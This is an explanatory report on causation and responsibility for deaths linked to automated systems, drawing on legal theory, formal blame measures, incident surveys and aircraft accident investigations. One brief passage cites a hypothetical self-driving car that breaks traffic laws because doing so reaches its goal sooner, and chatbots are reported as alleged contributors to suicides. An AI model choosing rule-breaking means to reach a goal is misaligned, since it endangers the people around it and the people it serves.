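# How the causal pathway to an AI-linked death affects moral judgement and policy

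## What does it mean to say that an AI caused a death?

Automated systems have played a part in people's deaths for decades. An airliner's flight computer pushes the nose down and the pilots cannot work out why. A car that steers and brakes itself hits a pedestrian while the person in the driver's seat looks at a phone. A teenager confides in a chatbot for months and then takes his own life. Reports often describe all of these as deaths caused by AI, a term that can cover both an old autopilot and the latest language model. The cases differ in their causal pathway, the chain of events and decisions that leads from what the system did to the person's death.

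People disagree about how much the causal pathway to an AI-linked death matters. Some think a technology should be judged only by how many people it kills and how many it saves. Others think blame, compensation and regulation should depend on the pathway, because a machine that kills with nobody able to stop it poses a different problem from a driver who stops watching the road or a person who acts on bad advice. This dispute is hard to follow, and harder to settle, because "caused" has several meanings, which lawyers have had the most practice at separating.

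### Picking one cause out of many

The law starts by testing whether a factor was a but-for cause of the death, meaning that the death would not have happened without it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes this as a basic requirement for holding a defendant liable for an injury.

In an invented case, a woman crosses an unlit road at night, well away from the nearest crossing, and a car hits and kills her. She would be alive if the car had braked, if she had walked to the crossing, if the council had mended the street lamp, or if a friend had not kept her talking for ten minutes beforehand. All of these are but-for causes, yet nobody would prosecute the friend. The but-for test rules out factors that made no difference, but it leaves far too many causes. Carro and Lagnado call the problem of choosing among them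 cause selection. They illustrate it with two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 and whose families have sued the companies behind the chatbots they used. Parental oversight and the authorities' duty to protect minors could also be among the contributing factors.

The but-for test can also leave too much out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes two huntsmen who fire independently at the same moment and kill a third person. Because either shot alone would have killed the victim, neither huntsman passes the but-for test, although plainly both should answer for the death. Some theorists therefore prefer the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), which asks whether a factor was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the harm. Both shots pass this test. A related difficulty is important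 for chatbots, because people act on many reasons at once, and advice can contribute to a decision even when no one can show that the person would have decided otherwise without it.

But-for causes can be traced back almost indefinitely, so the law also requires what English-speaking lawyers usually call proximate cause. This means that the link between conduct and harm must be close enough, or of the right kind, to support responsibility. If a doctor carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to commit a murder, the doctor's carelessness may be a but-for cause of the murder, but the doctor is not legally responsible for it.

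The best-known account of what counts as close enough is in *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They thought that the law borrows from common sense. When people explain a harm, they look for something abnormal in the circumstances or for a free and deliberate human act, and once they find one they tend not to look past it. Lawyers call a later event of this kind an intervening act and say that it breaks the chain of causation. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, B deliberately pours oil on it and the forest burns down. On their account, B caused the forest fire and A did not. The intervening act need not be a crime, or even human. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, lists acts of nature, the conduct of third parties and the claimant's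 own conduct. If a violent storm further damages a ship already holed in a collision, the collision may no longer count as a cause of the further damage.

This account describes how people think fairly well. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Andrew Summers draws on experimental psychology and finds good empirical support for both of Hart and Honoré's principles, abnormality and choice. Whether courts should reason this way is more doubtful. Suppose a careless motorist injures a pedestrian and the hospital then gives her the wrong treatment. Critics say that the test of whether the treatment was "abnormal" enough to break the chain of causation is too vague to decide the case and conceals a choice about who should pay. They think the court should ask directly whether the hospital should bear the risk of its own mistakes. Honoré answered that people need limits on what counts as their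 doing, because otherwise a student's exam success would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a vehicle, an animal or a fire can be among the causes of harm, but only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible for it. Showing that an AI system caused a death therefore doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Whoever is responsible may not have caused the death. Employers, for example, are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work because the law places that risk on them.

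### The pathways

The causal pathways to deaths that involve automated systems differ mainly in what selected the fatal action, whether any human could have stopped it, and whether the system contributed by influencing a person's own decision.

| Pathway | What selected the fatal action? | Was a human in a position to stop it? | Did the effect pass through a person's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
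| Direct AI action | The system | No | No |
| Reliance death | Usually the system, sometimes a person it misled | Yes, at least on paper | In part: someone trusted the system or stopped watching it |
| Influence death | The person who dies | Yes, the person who dies and perhaps others | Yes |
| Deliberate misuse | A human who wants the harm | Yes, that human | Yes |

Direct AI action does not require intention. A driverless car that misclassifies a person as a shadow and drives on has acted directly. Goal-directed harm is the narrower case in which the system itself selects a harmful means to a goal. *On Defining “Killer AI”* (Summers and Coronado, 2023) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that comes close to this. Its programmers prioritize arrival times, and it ignores traffic laws because doing so gets it there sooner.

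In a reliance death, someone whose job was to fly, drive, supervise or check depended on automation that failed, or that they misused or misunderstood. The human is part of the safety design, so an explanation of the death has to cover both the machine and the person.

In an influence death, a system's words or recommendations contribute to a person's own fatal act. The idea of an intervening act applies most strongly here, because the last step is the victim's choice. But the idea covers only free and informed choices, and a child, a person in acute distress, or someone who has received false information may not be making one. In ordinary speech, we readily say that a person who deceives or coerces someone caused them to act, but we are more reluctant to say this of a person who merely gave advice.

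Deliberate misuse puts a wrongdoer between the system and the victim, as when somebody uses a program to design a weapon. The program may well be a but-for cause, meaning that the death would not have happened without it, but Hart and Honoré would trace the cause back only as far as the person who used the weapon.

### Three cars

Driving has the most exact vocabulary for who should be doing what. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard, defines six levels of automation. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, describes them in plainer words. The table below draws on both.

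| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and takes over at once when needed |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions and can bring itself to a safe state | Rides |
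| 5 | Drives wherever a competent human could | Rides |

Level 2 is supervised automation, and driverless operation, as in a robotaxi, is Level 4. The levels describe the manufacturer's chosen design and don't change with how anyone behaves during a trip. SAE International points out that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. Under its standard, these roles are technical and have no legal meaning, so an investigator can use a car's level to determine who should have been watching, but not who is liable.

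Now put three different cars on the unlit road.

In the first case, a Level 2 car's system detects the woman and begins to brake. The driver takes this for a false alarm, overrides the system by pressing the accelerator, and hits her. The driver chose the fatal action, so this is an ordinary death by human driving. If he would have driven on in the same way without the automation, it is not even a but-for cause, although it was running two seconds before the impact.

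The second car is also at Level 2, but this time the system fails to recognise her and holds its speed. The driver is reading a message on his phone and would have seen her in time if he had been watching. The system's failure and the driver's inattention are both but-for causes, and this is a reliance death. The inattention doesn't fit well as an intervening act, because it is an omission that runs alongside the system's failure rather than a later, deliberate act. We would normally say that the driver failed to prevent the death, though the law can hold a person responsible for failing to prevent a harm they had a duty to prevent. Hart and Honoré's other principle, abnormality, gives no clear answer either. The system's failure seems abnormal if it brakes correctly almost every time, but the driver's reading is the abnormal event when judged against what a driver ought to do.

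The third car is driverless. Its software misclassifies the woman and does not stop the car. Nobody on board has the job of watching the road, so the death is a case of direct AI action. People also contributed to the death. Engineers trained the software, managers judged it ready, and the woman chose to cross there. But the engineers and managers made their decisions months earlier about a whole fleet, and none of them could have stopped this car that night. Some philosophers doubt that anyone in such a case meets the usual conditions for being responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap.

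### Putting a number on it

If the second death has two but-for causes, it's tempting to ask how much each contributed. In 2004 two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that looks as if it might answer. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

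1 / (1 + *k*),

and it is 0 for anything that was not a cause at all. Their main illustration is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive as things stood, so *k* is 0 and each voter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

In the second car's case, the woman dies only because the system failed and the driver was inattentive. Correcting either failure alone would save her, so each has *k* = 0 and scores 1, and the scores add up to 2.

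Now suppose the car is going faster, so that it can miss her only if the system brakes and the driver also steers. Neither happens. Either failure would have been enough to kill her, so correcting the system's failure alone would not save her. The outcome depends on the system only if we first suppose that the driver steered. That is one change, so *k* = 1 and the system's failure scores 1/2, as does the driver's.

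The scores are not shares of the fault, although two scores of 1/2 look like an even split. Shares would add up to 1, but the scores at the lower speed added up to 2, and the eleven voters' scores of 1/6 each add up to nearly 2. The scores also do not measure how badly anyone behaved. The system made the same mistake and the driver read the same message in both versions, yet their scores differed. If worn tyres would by themselves also have made the collision unavoidable, the system's score at the higher speed would fall to 1/3, even though its software was no better.

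Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure of responsibility. They also acknowledge that it conflicts with American tort law, where a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because a second wrongdoer also contributed. Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover the whole loss from whichever wrongdoer can pay.

The measure does capture how much an outcome depended on one component. On nights when the woman crosses safely, the system and the driver each score 1/2 for her survival if either would have stopped the car without the other, because each had a backup. Once the driver stops watching, the system scores 1 for every safe crossing, so the measure shows the loss of the backup before anyone is hurt.

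Fault in the everyday sense depends on what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility an act would have across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each situation was. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live round and nobody knows which, the man who fires it has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. To use invented figures, suppose the distracted driver believed his system would miss a pedestrian in his path once in a thousand times. His degree of blame for looking away at that moment is 1/1000. If a court decides he should have known the true figure was one in ten, his degree of blame is 1/10. The formula doesn't specify which of the two beliefs to use, and most of the argument over a real crash of this kind would be about that.

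The framework also differs from Hart and Honoré's account of the forest fire. For Chockler and Halpern, A is also a cause if B would not have lit a fire without seeing A's, however deliberate B's act was. The difference is large for influence deaths, because a chatbot's words would count among the causes wherever the person would not have acted without them, even if the person chose freely. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, later considered a refined definition that includes normality and typicality, because both are known to affect what people call a cause. That brings the formal theory somewhat closer to Hart and Honoré's.

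### Counting the steps

Summers and Coronado wanted a practical way to distinguish an AI that kills from one that is only involved in a death. They define a Killer AI as a system using AI techniques that, "either by design or by circumstance, directly lead to physical harm or death". They consider it obvious whether a physical system, such as a car or a weapon, leads directly to harm. For software that produces only words, rankings or designs, they propose counting "subsequent reactions", the steps between the output and the harm that need somebody outside the system to make a decision and carry it out. The system is directly responsible if the count falls below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the harm the system could do. The four grades of severity are harm to one or a few people, harm to many, death of one or a few, and death of many. A group of developers, academics and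 legislators would grade each system, but the proposal gives no numbers for the thresholds.

Summers and Coronado try the rule on two cases. Molly Russell was a girl who took her own life in 2017 after Instagram and Pinterest had filled her feeds with material that romanticised self-harm. They count her own act as the only reaction, since she did not choose her distress, and so they hold the algorithms directly responsible. In the second case, researchers used a drug-discovery program to search for poisons, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Somebody would still have to make a compound and then release it, which counts as two reactions, but the threshold would be much higher with so many lives at stake.

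The proposal does account for influence deaths, which a cruder rule would exclude on the grounds that software cannot touch anyone. Its weakness is how it counts reactions. Summers and Coronado admit that any step "can be broken down infinitely", and they propose merging sub-steps that can happen in any order into a single reaction. Buying the chemicals and finding a laboratory can happen in either order, so they merge. But nobody can combine chemicals before obtaining them, so by the same rule making the weapon is at least two reactions, and the total rises from two to three. Because the total depends on how the same events are described, the method can't determine where directness ends.

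The sliding threshold has a different fault, in that it makes directness depend on how severe the harm could be. Suppose two programs produce outputs that each need three human steps before anyone dies, but one could kill a single person and the other could kill thousands. If the threshold is two steps for the first and five for the second, only the second program is "directly" responsible, although both causal chains have the same steps. Severity is a good reason to demand more care from a developer, or to make the developer carry more of the risk, and the law can do both openly. But severity is not evidence of how a death came about. Part of the problem may be that Summers and Coronado summarize proximate cause as "but for", which conflates the factual test with the question of where responsibility should stop.

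The classification also fails to distinguish a supervised car from a driverless one. Both are physical systems, so both are classed as direct without counting human reactions. This leaves out the distracted driver. Counting reactions would still leave him out, because a reaction is something a person does, and he failed to act.

### Which pathways are on record

*Death by AI* (Tuovinen, April 2026) gives some idea of how often each pathway occurs. It searched three public databases of AI incidents for deaths and near-deaths and sorted them into five categories: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents.

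Robots make up by far the largest category, with more than 50 incidents, though many of these involve no AI. Industrial robots usually follow conventional programs, and surgeons control surgical robots remotely. Well over 30 incidents are fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles, the vast majority of them Teslas. In many of these, it is unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on at the time, and the classification depends on this. A headline about a fatal Tesla crash could describe any of three cases. If Autopilot was on and the driver had stopped watching, the death resembles the one with the second car. If the driver had overridden Autopilot, the death resembles the one with the first car. If Autopilot was off throughout, the crash was an ordinary one.

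About 15 incidents involve robotic weapons or other military uses. In almost all of them, a human decided to attack. Tuovinen names two possible exceptions, the use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya and Russian forces' use of KUB-BLA drones in Ukraine. These weapons are hard to place in the typology because a commander launches the drone intending to kill, but the drone may then select whom to kill.

In the essential services category, software typically informs an institution's decision. One entry concerns a gunfire-detection system linked to a police operation in which a teenager was killed, and another concerns a system that ranked patients waiting for a liver. Where officials acted on a wrong output that they should have checked, these cases are closest to reliance deaths. The hazardous guidance category includes people who died following a navigation app's directions, which could equally be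 classed as reliance or influence deaths. The recommendation cases are mostly alleged influence deaths involving TikTok or Instagram. In two others, YouTube is accused of helping to radicalise terrorists, who then decided to kill. Among conversational agents, Tuovinen found two cases in which people suspected that a chatbot had driven someone to suicide. There is no separate category for goal-directed harm.

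Tuovinen calls these findings tentative. One person sorted the cases, and each database has its own rules about what to count. The number of Tesla crashes partly reflects the number of Teslas on the road, so it is weak evidence of how safe the cars are. The survey is already dated for chatbots because the search took place in April 2025. The evidence about chatbots is also weaker. A crash investigator can often establish whether a car braked, whereas the but-for question of whether a person would have lived without a particular conversation may have no provable answer.

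## How has automation contributed to deaths in aircraft?

Aviation offers the best evidence about reliance deaths because airliners carry recorders and official investigators publish their findings. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and its recorders lay on the seabed for 23 months before searchers recovered them. The recorders held 1,300 measurements of the flight and two hours of cockpit sound. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, used this data in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) to reconstruct, almost second by second, what the aircraft and its pilots did.

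An airliner's autopilot steers and holds altitude, and its autothrottle (Airbus calls it autothrust) adjusts engine power. On a typical long flight, the pilots steer by hand for only a few minutes. The rest of the time they supervise the automation and must be ready to take over if something goes wrong. Long before Flight 447, psychologists doubted whether people could do this job well.

### Why supervising a reliable machine is hard

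*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of these doubts. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge wrote that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate and to monitor the automated ones.

Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments for the claim that it is "humanly impossible" for even a motivated person to keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. "Humanly impossible" is too strong a description of those results, but someone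 who misses a quarter of the signals is a poor final safeguard. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed.

Her deeper objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check that those decisions are correct. If the computer is faster and takes more into account, the person cannot check its working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

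Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may no longer be good at running it when he has to take over. He overcorrects, and then he can't tell whether the swings on his instruments come from the original fault or from his own corrections. He also lacks a feel for the state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on very little information. The handover also tends to come when something is wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

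Written procedures only partly solve this, because they cannot cover every situation. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to supply the intelligence. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her argument using case studies from three fields and found that the ironies persisted.

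*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation complacency, the drop in monitoring that occurs when people supervise a system that nearly always works. It finds that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, so a supervisor need not be lazy to become complacent.

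Parasuraman had shown this in a 1993 experiment with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults that the program missed. When the program's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of those faults. When the reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they caught 82%. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

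So people could see the faults when they looked. They had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which is sensible while the program works. The volunteers were not airline pilots, and the program missed faults far more often than a real autopilot fails. But rarer failures give people even less reason to look, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also susceptible to this lapse in monitoring and that simple practice does not overcome it.

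Automation bias is an error closely related to complacency, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence themselves. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by whether the machine gives incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, or no advice, which exposes complacency. For example, a pilot shows automation bias by following a faulty display into a climb, and complacency by not noticing that the automatic speed control has stopped working.

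### Asiana 214

Autopilots and autothrottles have many modes, and the same lever can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. It contributed to three deaths on 6 July 2013, when Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 carrying 307 people from Seoul, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco.

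The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the American accident investigators, describes a crew landing by eye in clear weather. They accepted an instruction from air traffic control to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, mismanaged the descent and ended up well above the normal path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". The aircraft was below the altitude selected for the autopilot, so in this mode it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

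The aircraft kept slowing down. At 500 feet it had slowed to the correct approach speed, 137 knots, but the engines were still idling and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Under Asiana's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point. They noticed the problem at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

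The NTSB identified four crew errors as the probable cause: the crew's "mismanagement of the airplane's descent", the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It listed "the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot flight director systems" as a contributing factor, and said that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described those systems inadequately. Fatigue and poor supervision by the instructor in the other seat also contributed.

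According to the NTSB's full *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, the pilot flying misunderstood how the 777's autopilot and autothrottle interact. He probably did not call out the mode he chose, and the instructor probably missed it because he was changing the flap setting. This closely resembles the 1993 experiment, in which manual work drew people's attention away from an automated task.

Asiana placed more of the blame on the aircraft. KQED's *Asiana Airlines warning system inadequate, crew too slow in crash at SFO* quotes the airline's claim that the equipment "led the crew to believe that the autothrottle was maintaining the airspeed". Asiana also said that test pilots had trouble landing under the same conditions in simulators. The airline had an obvious interest in this explanation, but if test pilots who knew what to expect still struggled, the crew's incompetence can't fully explain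 the crash.

### Air France 447

On the Asiana flight, the automatic speed control stopped without anyone noticing. The two pilots on Air France 447 knew the automation had disengaged, leaving them to fly at night and in turbulence, but they had no idea what had gone wrong.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It measured its airspeed with pitot tubes, small probes that face into the airflow. The captain had gone to rest without making clear that his relief was the copilot flying from the right-hand seat. That copilot was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, less than half as many as the colleague monitoring him.

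| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit. |
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the pitot tubes. The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The right-hand copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. He soon notices that they are climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend. |
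| About 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again, after 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stops. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down. The speed readings return and the stall warning starts again. |
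| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Normally the A330's flight computers prevent a pilot from stalling it. When the speed readings disagreed, the computers switched to rules called alternate law, which lack this protection. The sensor fault therefore made the copilot fly by hand and also removed a safeguard against his mistakes.

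The design of the stall warning made matters worse. The computers reject readings of the wing's angle when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without those readings. The warning therefore stopped when the aircraft was in an extreme stall and started again after the pilot had correctly lowered the nose. Neither pilot mentioned the warning.

The BEA wrote that the accident resulted from a "succession of events" and listed six. The first was the inconsistent airspeed readings that disconnected the autopilot. The other five concerned the crew, starting with "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" and ending with their failure to diagnose the stall. The investigators attributed these events to a combination of factors, several of which arose long before the flight. They included "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual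 aeroplane handling" and the lack of a clear display showing the crew that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators had also failed to notice that earlier crews repeatedly did not apply the procedure for lost airspeed.

All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but they had not practised flying by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings. The BEA thought the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information. The manual contained a procedure for this, but pilots had to identify the problem before they could look it up.

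This is very close to Bainbridge's warning about training people to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence. The BEA went further, observing that the safety model assumed pilots would steady the aircraft before diagnosing the fault. On Flight 447 the failure to steady the aircraft made the fault impossible to diagnose, so the two safeguards were never independent. A risk estimate that treated them as independent would have been too low.

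### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Asiana and Air France crashes, a pilot's inputs took the aircraft out of safe flight, whereas in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, which tended to raise the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. A pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, it would act again. Boeing's manuals and training for MAX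 pilots did not explain MCAS.

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Mechanics had recently replaced its left-hand sensor with one that read 21 degrees too high. From take-off, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column, and his instruments showed different readings from the copilot's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the copilot, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

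A different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. They cut the power to the motor that drives the stabiliser, flew on by hand and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out much of what had happened, including the stall warning.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the American aviation regulator, the FAA, told pilots that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly and that they should respond by using the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the left-hand sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew used the switches, but the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the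 nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

The investigators assigned the causes differently. Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors in 2019 and declined to rank them. They included the reliance on a single sensor, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, the missing information about MCAS, the badly calibrated sensor, the incomplete log and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's investigators concluded in 2022 that the probable cause was the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but said the crew's handling of the thrust and trim was also part of it. The Ethiopians blamed the sensor's failure on an electrical fault that dated from manufacture, while the NTSB thought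 that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor.

These crashes are hard to assign to any one pathway. The crews had a switch that could stop MCAS, which would rule out direct action by the system. But the pilots of Flight 610 weren't relying on MCAS in any ordinary sense, because nobody had explained to them that the aircraft had it. The evening crew stopped it without that knowledge, but this doesn't show that most crews would have, and the third pilot may have made the difference. The Ethiopian pilots died even though they knew about the danger and used the remedy.

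To be in a position to stop the machine, a human therefore needs knowledge and time as well as a switch. If a switch were enough, a manufacturer could turn any direct death into a reliance death by fitting one. A more realistic test is whether a competent crew had a good chance of working out what to do, and by that test Flight 610 comes close to direct action.

### The A320 software fault of 2025

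On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down in cruise with its autopilot on. The BEA's notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the movement lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Aviation A2Z's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus After A320 Suddenly Loses Altitude* (2026) reports that the pilots diverted to Tampa and that, by the NTSB's preliminary count, eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries.

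Four weeks later, Airbus warned that a large part of its A320 fleet would need a software fix because intense solar radiation could corrupt data (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). The company's alert, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, traced the weakness to one model of ELAC running software version L104, so airlines had to go back to version L103+. European regulators made the fix compulsory on the day of the alert. They feared an uncommanded movement of the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose, according to FLYING Magazine's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

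The cause of the JetBlue descent isn't settled. Adam Report (2026), a blog, reproduces text that appears to come from the NTSB, and that text describes the design of the ELAC software only as a "possible contributing factor". Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus point out that the French notice mentions a switchover and not radiation. They also allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring glitch, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Corrupted data might have prompted the switchover, which would make both explanations right, but that is a guess.

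The autopilot ended the dive, whatever started it, and the pilots could have done little in those few seconds. Other A320s with the same hardware and software shared the weakness. A programming error can endanger thousands of aircraft at once, whereas a pilot who misreads a display endangers only one. But a fix can be applied just as widely, and in this case it came before anybody had died.

### What carries over to AI

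None of these systems used machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules for the autothrottle's HOLD mode, the stall warning's cut-off at 60 knots and MCAS's repeated commands, and in each case the equipment followed those rules. The BEA could therefore find out exactly why the stall warning had stopped. When a system has learned its behaviour from data, there may be no such rule to find, and investigators may be able to establish what it did but not why. Mode confusion also changes, because a manual can describe a 777's fixed list of modes, although Boeing's did so badly, but may not cover every situation in which a learned system behaves differently.

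The lessons about human operators carry over to AI better, because limited attention and fading skills don't depend on how the machine works inside. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which a person monitors AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Her objection about checking seems at least as strong there, since a person can rarely follow an agent's work as fast as the agent produces it. She recommended that a computer under close human supervision should make decisions using methods, and at a speed, that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which a language model doesn't do when it writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

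However, these crashes are a poor basis for estimating how often supervision of AI will fail. Airline pilots work in pairs, and their employers test them regularly in simulators. Most people who check the work of an AI system have no comparable training, so they may do worse. But someone reviewing a document usually has more time to think than a pilot in a falling aircraft. Accident reports also leave out flights where automation prevented a crash, so we can't judge from them whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall.

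### Pilot error or design failure?

On 24 June 2014 the NTSB announced its findings on Asiana 214. The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *NTSB: Asiana pilots to blame for crash in San Francisco*, while the public radio station WGBH ran *NTSB: Too Much Technology, Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014). The first headline fits the probable cause, which begins with the crew's handling of the descent. The second fits the contributing factors, which include how Boeing designed and documented the autothrottle and how Asiana trained its pilots. The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that designers who tried to compensate for unreliable humans had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types".

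ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* lists the NTSB's recommendations, which included more manual flying for Asiana's pilots, a better low-energy alert, and a review of how the 777's automatic flight system had been certified. Safety investigators can trace a crash to several causes because they are looking for anything that might prevent the next one. The BEA states that its investigations do not aim to apportion blame or liability. A criminal court, however, has to decide whether particular defendants caused the deaths, and the French courts have given opposite answers about Flight 447.

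In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. Millennium Post's *Airbus and Air France face verdict over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that the judges thought the companies had made mistakes, but found too little evidence of a direct link between their decisions and the crash. The prosecutors had also argued for acquittal, but later appealed. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026, from AFP), the appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

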